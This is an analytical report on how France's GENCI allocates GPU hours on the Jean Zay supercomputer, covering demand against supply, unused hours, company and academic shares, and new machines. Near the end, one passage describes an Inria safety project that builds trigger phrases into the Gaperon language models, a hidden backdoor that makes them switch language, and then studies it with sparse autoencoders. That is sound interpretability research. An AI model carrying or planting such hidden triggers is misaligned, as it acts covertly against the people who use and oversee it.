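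The Nvidia programme is meant to give more direct access. GENCI's *Fast-track to success* (2025) announced "privileged access" to the AI Factory's services, including its computers, for members of two free Nvidia schemes, Inception for startups and Connect for software vendors. Participants would be "encouraged" to publish, which sounded weaker than the usual requirement. But when the programme launched the following June, GENCI limited free computing to Inception members doing open research (*AI Factory France × NVIDIA Program Launches at VivaTech*, 2026).

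A French startup doing open research could already use Jean Zay for free, so it mostly gains technical help from the programme. The programme may matter more to startups elsewhere in Europe, because it admits companies that do their research anywhere in Europe, while GENCI's 2023 rules require them to do it in France. But according to the footnotes, only companies from the countries of the AI Factory's partners can use the French machines, and access to machines elsewhere in Europe depends on agreements with other AI Factories.

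It isn't clear what "privileged" means in practice. If Inception members got faster or more lenient reviews, startups that build on rival chips would be at a disadvantage. Nvidia also made the GPUs in Jean Zay and has joined the AI Factory's advisory committee, so GENCI should explain what the term means.

Pleias was among the first startups in the programme. Its chief executive, Anastasia Stasenko, says the company used a grant of time on Jean Zay and help from Nvidia's engineers to build Nemotron-Personas-France and Nemotron-Personas-Belgium, two datasets of synthetic personas. She gives the engineers' help as much credit as the processors.

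The Scaleway partnership deals with a later stage, when a company wants to use its model commercially. Scaleway, which belongs to the French telecoms group iliad, signed it with GENCI and the CNRS in June 2025. The partners want to make it easy to move AI work between Jean Zay and Scaleway's machines, and to use Scaleway's GPUs when the public ones are full. They also plan a joint laboratory to make AI computing more efficient. The announcement doesn't specify who would pay for the use of Scaleway's GPUs, so it may not be free for startups.

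The partnership's first public example is Sillon, a model that Pleias developed with the Paris transport operator RATP. GENCI reported in July 2026 that the partners trained it on GENCI's public machines and then deployed it automatically on Scaleway's private ones. GENCI doesn't name the public machine or give the number of hours used. This split fits the rules on free access, since training a model can be open research, while running it daily for a transport company is a commercial service.

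## How far does demand exceed supply, and who receives the hours?

In 2025, teams asked GENCI for about 1.4 times as many GPU hours as it awarded. Requests for Jean Zay's H100 partition are two to three times its capacity, according to the director of IDRIS. GENCI and the CNRS also say that demand for Jean Zay as a whole is five times supply, but this doesn't match GENCI's other numbers. Academic teams receive most of the hours, but companies get about twice as many per project and seem to be the main users of the newest processors.

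### Growth since 2019

Jean Zay started up in 2019. In October 2022, GENCI counted about 400 AI projects among the roughly 1,000 projects on its machines. For 2025, GENCI reports 1,693 AI projects on Jean Zay and Adastra.

| Year | AI projects | Applications, all fields | GPU hours requested | AI's share of GPU hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 400 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 1,106 created | – | – | – |
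| 2024 | 1,201 created | 2,117 | 140 million | 66% |
| 2025 | 1,693 supported | 2,489 | 171 million | 76% |

The project counts aren't fully comparable across years. For 2023 and 2024, Lechantre counts projects created during the year and notes that about twice as many were active. The 2025 figure covers all AI projects that used the machines, some of which probably began in 2024. Growth in 2025 may therefore have been well below the 41 per cent implied by the table.

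Applications and hours are more reliable measures of demand. According to GENCI's *Rapport d'activités 2024* and the 2025 edition, applications rose by 18 per cent between the two years and requested GPU hours by 22 per cent. Most of the growth in GPU hours came from more applications, not larger ones. Requests for conventional processors hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.6 billion core hours.

Within AI, the number of larger projects is growing fastest. New regular AI projects rose from 98 in 2023 to 151 in 2024, while new dynamic ones rose from 1,008 to 1,050. Regular projects under CT10, the AI committee, increased by about another 30 per cent in 2025. Other fields are also moving to GPUs. Astrophysicists and geophysicists asked for 86 per cent more GPU hours in 2025 than in 2024, though their total was still small, at 2.3 million hours.

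GENCI awarded 34 million normalised GPU hours in A20, the first call of 2026. Two calls of that size would award 68 million hours a year, a little more than half of what GENCI seems to have awarded by all routes in 2025. Dynamic access probably accounts for much of the rest, since a thousand full-sized dynamic allocations would total 50 million hours. As of 19 September, GENCI (2026) had announced no awards for the second call, A21, whose allocation committee was due to meet in October.

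### Do requests reach five times Jean Zay's capacity?

Antoine Petit of the CNRS writes in GENCI's annual report for 2025 that requests were nearly five times Jean Zay's capacity. In a review of AI in 2025, GENCI puts the machine's saturation over the past year at "a factor of five". Neither document explains how its figure was calculated or specifies a partition or call.

GENCI's totals suggest much less pressure. It awarded nearly 100 million normalised GPU hours to AI projects in 2025 and puts this at 80 per cent of all GPU hours awarded, so the total must have been about 125 million. Teams requested 171 million, or 1.4 times as many. (GENCI doesn't label the 171 million as normalised, but that is its usual unit.)

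These totals cover all three national centres, so the ratio of demand to supply on Jean Zay could be above the average. But demand can't have been five times supply over the whole year and the whole machine. Running without a break, the V100 partition would supply 16 million normalised hours a year and the A100 partition 7 million. The H100 partition would supply nearly 13 million H100 hours, which is more than 25 million normalised hours even if an H100 counts as only two V100s, like the slower A100. Jean Zay's capacity is therefore at least 48 million normalised hours a year. Five times that is 240 million, far more than teams requested on all the machines together.

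A mix-up of units might explain the claim. Before normalisation, Jean Zay's 3,704 GPUs supply about 32 million hours a year, and 171 million is 5.3 times that, which is roughly the published factor. But this ratio compares V100 hours with hours on much faster chips. This explanation is only a guess, and the factor could also describe jobs waiting in the queue or requests for one partition in one call.

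Pierre-François Lavallée, the director of IDRIS, writes in the annual report that requests for the new extension were two to three times the available capacity. His figure is the best available guide for a team that wants H100 time, though a centre that needs money for new machines has some reason to emphasise demand.

The overall ratio of 1.4 may understate demand, because the 50,000-hour ceiling limits dynamic requests and some teams may not apply if they expect a refusal. It may also overstate demand, because the hours are free and applicants have little reason to limit their requests.

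Marjorie Bertolus, who chairs the evaluation committee, writes in the same annual report that GENCI satisfied the great majority of requests, as in previous years. This can be true even if demand is well above supply, because she appears to be counting applications, not hours. Suppose 90 teams ask for 50,000 hours each and ten teams ask for 1 million each, for a total of 14.5 million hours. If the machine can supply only half of that, GENCI can still satisfy 90% of applicants by giving the small teams everything they asked for. The ten large teams would then split the remaining 2.75 million hours, and each would get just over a quarter of its request.

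If GENCI shares out the hours roughly this way, a team with a modest request is unlikely to be cut despite the headline figures, and the risk falls mainly on teams that want to train large models.

### Why did AI projects use only half of their hours?

CT10 awarded 74 million normalised GPU hours in 2025, but its projects used 36 million, or 49 per cent, which seems odd for a machine that is supposed to be saturated. Lechantre reports that projects in theoretical and plasma physics used 80 per cent of their awarded GPU hours in 2024, and 114 per cent of their awarded hours on conventional processors.

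Timing may explain much of the gap. GENCI's wording suggests that the 74 million hours went to projects that began in 2025, and allocations run for a year from their start. Projects from the May call had eight of their twelve months in 2025, and those from the November call had two. If the two calls were equally large and teams used their hours evenly, they would have used 42 per cent by the end of December. For dynamic projects, which start throughout the year, the figure would be about half. On these assumptions, a rate of 49 per cent would be normal.

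This explanation holds only if the 36 million hours cover just what those same projects used before the end of the year, which GENCI doesn't specify. If the figure also includes older projects, the shortfall is real. The comparison with physics also casts doubt on the explanation, because the calendar would have affected physics projects too if GENCI had counted them in the same way.

There are several other possible causes:

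- Lechantre mentions staffing problems, bugs and poor estimates as reasons that teams might give for not using their hours.
- The H100 partition became fully operational only in December 2025, so some teams may have had to wait for it.
- Teams with small projects may ask for the full 50,000 hours to be safe. CT10 assessed just over 80 regular projects out of the 1,198 it supported, so around 1,100 were probably dynamic. At the ceiling, they would account for up to 55 million of the 74 million hours.
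- On a busy machine, jobs wait in the queue, and a team can run out of time before it runs out of hours.

If hours go unused because of queues, only more processors will help. If teams ask for too much, GENCI could free up hours by awarding less or by taking unused hours back sooner. The potential gain is large, because the 38 million unused hours exceed everything GENCI awarded in A20. Once each year's allocations have expired, GENCI could publish how much of them was used, with dynamic and regular projects listed separately. That would largely settle which cause is responsible.

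### Companies and academic teams

According to GENCI's AI review, companies have 12 per cent of the projects and 21 per cent of the hours across all GENCI's GPUs, and academic teams have the rest. The average company project therefore receives about twice as many hours as the average academic one. A few very large training runs could produce that difference, so a typical startup doesn't necessarily get more than a typical laboratory.

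The balance is very different on the H100 partition, where GENCI says companies account for 70 per cent of the hours used, or "around 630,000" hours a year. The 630,000 figure can't be right, because it would mean the whole partition delivered only 900,000 hours, about 7 per cent of what it can supply in a year. LightOn's 800,000 hours alone exceed the supposed total for all companies.

The figure of 630,000 hours may be the annual capacity of Dalia, the small Blackwell computer, whose 72 processors would supply 630,720 hours if they ran all year. GENCI may have put it in the wrong sentence, though it hasn't published a correction. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of what companies use on Jean Zay.

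The 70 per cent could still be correct, but it is difficult to reconcile with the 21 per cent. The H100 partition provides about 47 per cent of the peak power of all GENCI's GPUs. If companies used 70 per cent of it and it was used as heavily as the other partitions, they would have about a third of all the computing, before counting their hours elsewhere. Both figures can be correct only if the H100s delivered less than their proportional share of the computing in 2025, or if GENCI calculated the two figures differently.

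GENCI names the companies Valeo, Linagora, pyannoteAI and Hugging Face as large users. Valeo and Linagora took part in the Grand Challenges on the partition, and pyannoteAI and Linagora took part in the trial of strategic allocations. The companies' share may therefore fall now that the partition is in normal service. If it doesn't, the criticism that free hours for companies crowd out universities would become much stronger, because it would apply to the part of Jean Zay that matters most for training large models.

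Some academic teams also receive very large amounts of time. Inria's projects used 12 per cent of GENCI's GPU capacity in 2025, slightly more than the year before. One project, led by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer in Bordeaux, received 2 million GPU hours on Jean Zay and Adastra to build agents that explore environments such as the video game Minecraft and learn by themselves.

By subject, physics and the life sciences each account for 20 per cent of AI projects, health for 16 per cent, the environment for 11 per cent and robotics for 7 per cent. GENCI also reports that in 2025, for the first time, it gave more hours to AI for science than to research on AI itself. This seems to be wrong by GENCI's own definition, which counts CT10's projects as research on AI and those of the other committees as AI for science. CT10 received 74 million of the nearly 100 million AI hours. The claim makes more sense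 if GENCI sorted the projects by subject. Physics, the life sciences, health and the environment together make up 67 per cent of AI projects, but only 29 per cent of AI projects fall outside CT10, so many of CT10's projects must be about science.

### Auditors and users

In 2023 the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, concluded that building a supercomputer for the national AI strategy was sensible and met a real need. Answers from the AI researchers it consulted supported this view. GENCI quotes the passage in its AI review. The finding supports the original decision to build Jean Zay, but it predates the H100 extension and doesn't help to judge how GENCI has allocated the new hours.

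In GENCI's own 2025 survey of users, 99 per cent were satisfied or very satisfied, and about 70 per cent expected to need more GPU time in future. A survey of users is a poor way to measure unmet demand, since people whose applications failed are unlikely to be in it. It does suggest that the people who get hours are generally satisfied with the system despite the queues.

### New machines

The H100 extension, which cost €40 million, is the largest response to the shortage so far. According to a press release carried in wallstreet-online's *GENCI and CNRS choose Eviden to make the Jean Zay supercomputer one of the most powerful in France*, that sum equals all previous investment in the machine. The state provided the money through its France 2030 investment programme and added €10 million for the engineers who help AI researchers use Jean Zay.

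The extension raised Jean Zay's peak power fourfold. The planned increase in capacity for AI was larger, a factor of 13, because AI programs can work with less precise numbers than most simulations. Demand for the new processors still exceeded supply within about a year. IDRIS didn't have enough electricity and cooling to run the extension alongside the whole conventional partition, so it dismantled more than half of that partition, and simulation projects had to move to Adastra in Montpellier.

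Dalia is much smaller. If its processors train models 2.5 times as fast as H100s, all 72 together equal about 180 H100s, or an eighth of the partition. It is more useful for trying out new methods than for shortening the queue. Linagora, for example, planned to train a version of its Lucie model there in a 4-bit number format that the older chips don't support.

Another early project on Dalia concerns AI safety. Inria's ALMAnaCH team in Paris is studying Gaperon, a family of French language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The team trains sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then try to work out what each feature represents. Inria built trigger phrases into Gaperon that make it switch to another language, so the team already knows one hidden behaviour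 and can look for the features behind it. GENCI expected the project to last three months, until early 2026.

Replacing the V100 processors from 2019 will be harder, mainly because of money. They make up half of Jean Zay's GPUs but only about an eighth of its peak power, so a fairly small number of modern chips could replace them. But another extension on the scale of the last one would cost nearly two years of GENCI's ordinary budget, and the H100s came from exceptional funding that followed a presidential announcement. GENCI's technology team is already studying the needs of a "Jean Zay Next", but Petit describes the budget as very uncertain.

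More capacity is coming at the other centres. GENCI plans to install one of AMD's new Helios systems in Montpellier, in addition to the extension of Adastra, to help researchers prepare for Alice Recoque. Alice Recoque is an exascale machine, able to perform at least a billion billion operations per second, roughly eight times Jean Zay's peak. It costs €554 million over five years of operation, and the European Union is paying about half.

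Alice Recoque won't ease demand for Jean Zay soon. Installation at the CEA's centre south of Paris was due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, and GENCI expects normal service at the end of 2027. The schedule has already slipped from the early 2026 date on one of Lechantre's slides. The machine will also use AMD processors, so teams may need to adapt programs written for Jean Zay's Nvidia chips. The three national centres plan a joint support team to help them.

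Teams that can't wait can apply for time on existing European supercomputers. EuroHPC has a call for AI and data-intensive projects every two months, and calls for larger projects every six months. According to figures Lechantre presented in October 2025, French teams had submitted 49 applications to these calls and EuroHPC had accepted 36, including seven of the nine for AI and data-intensive work.
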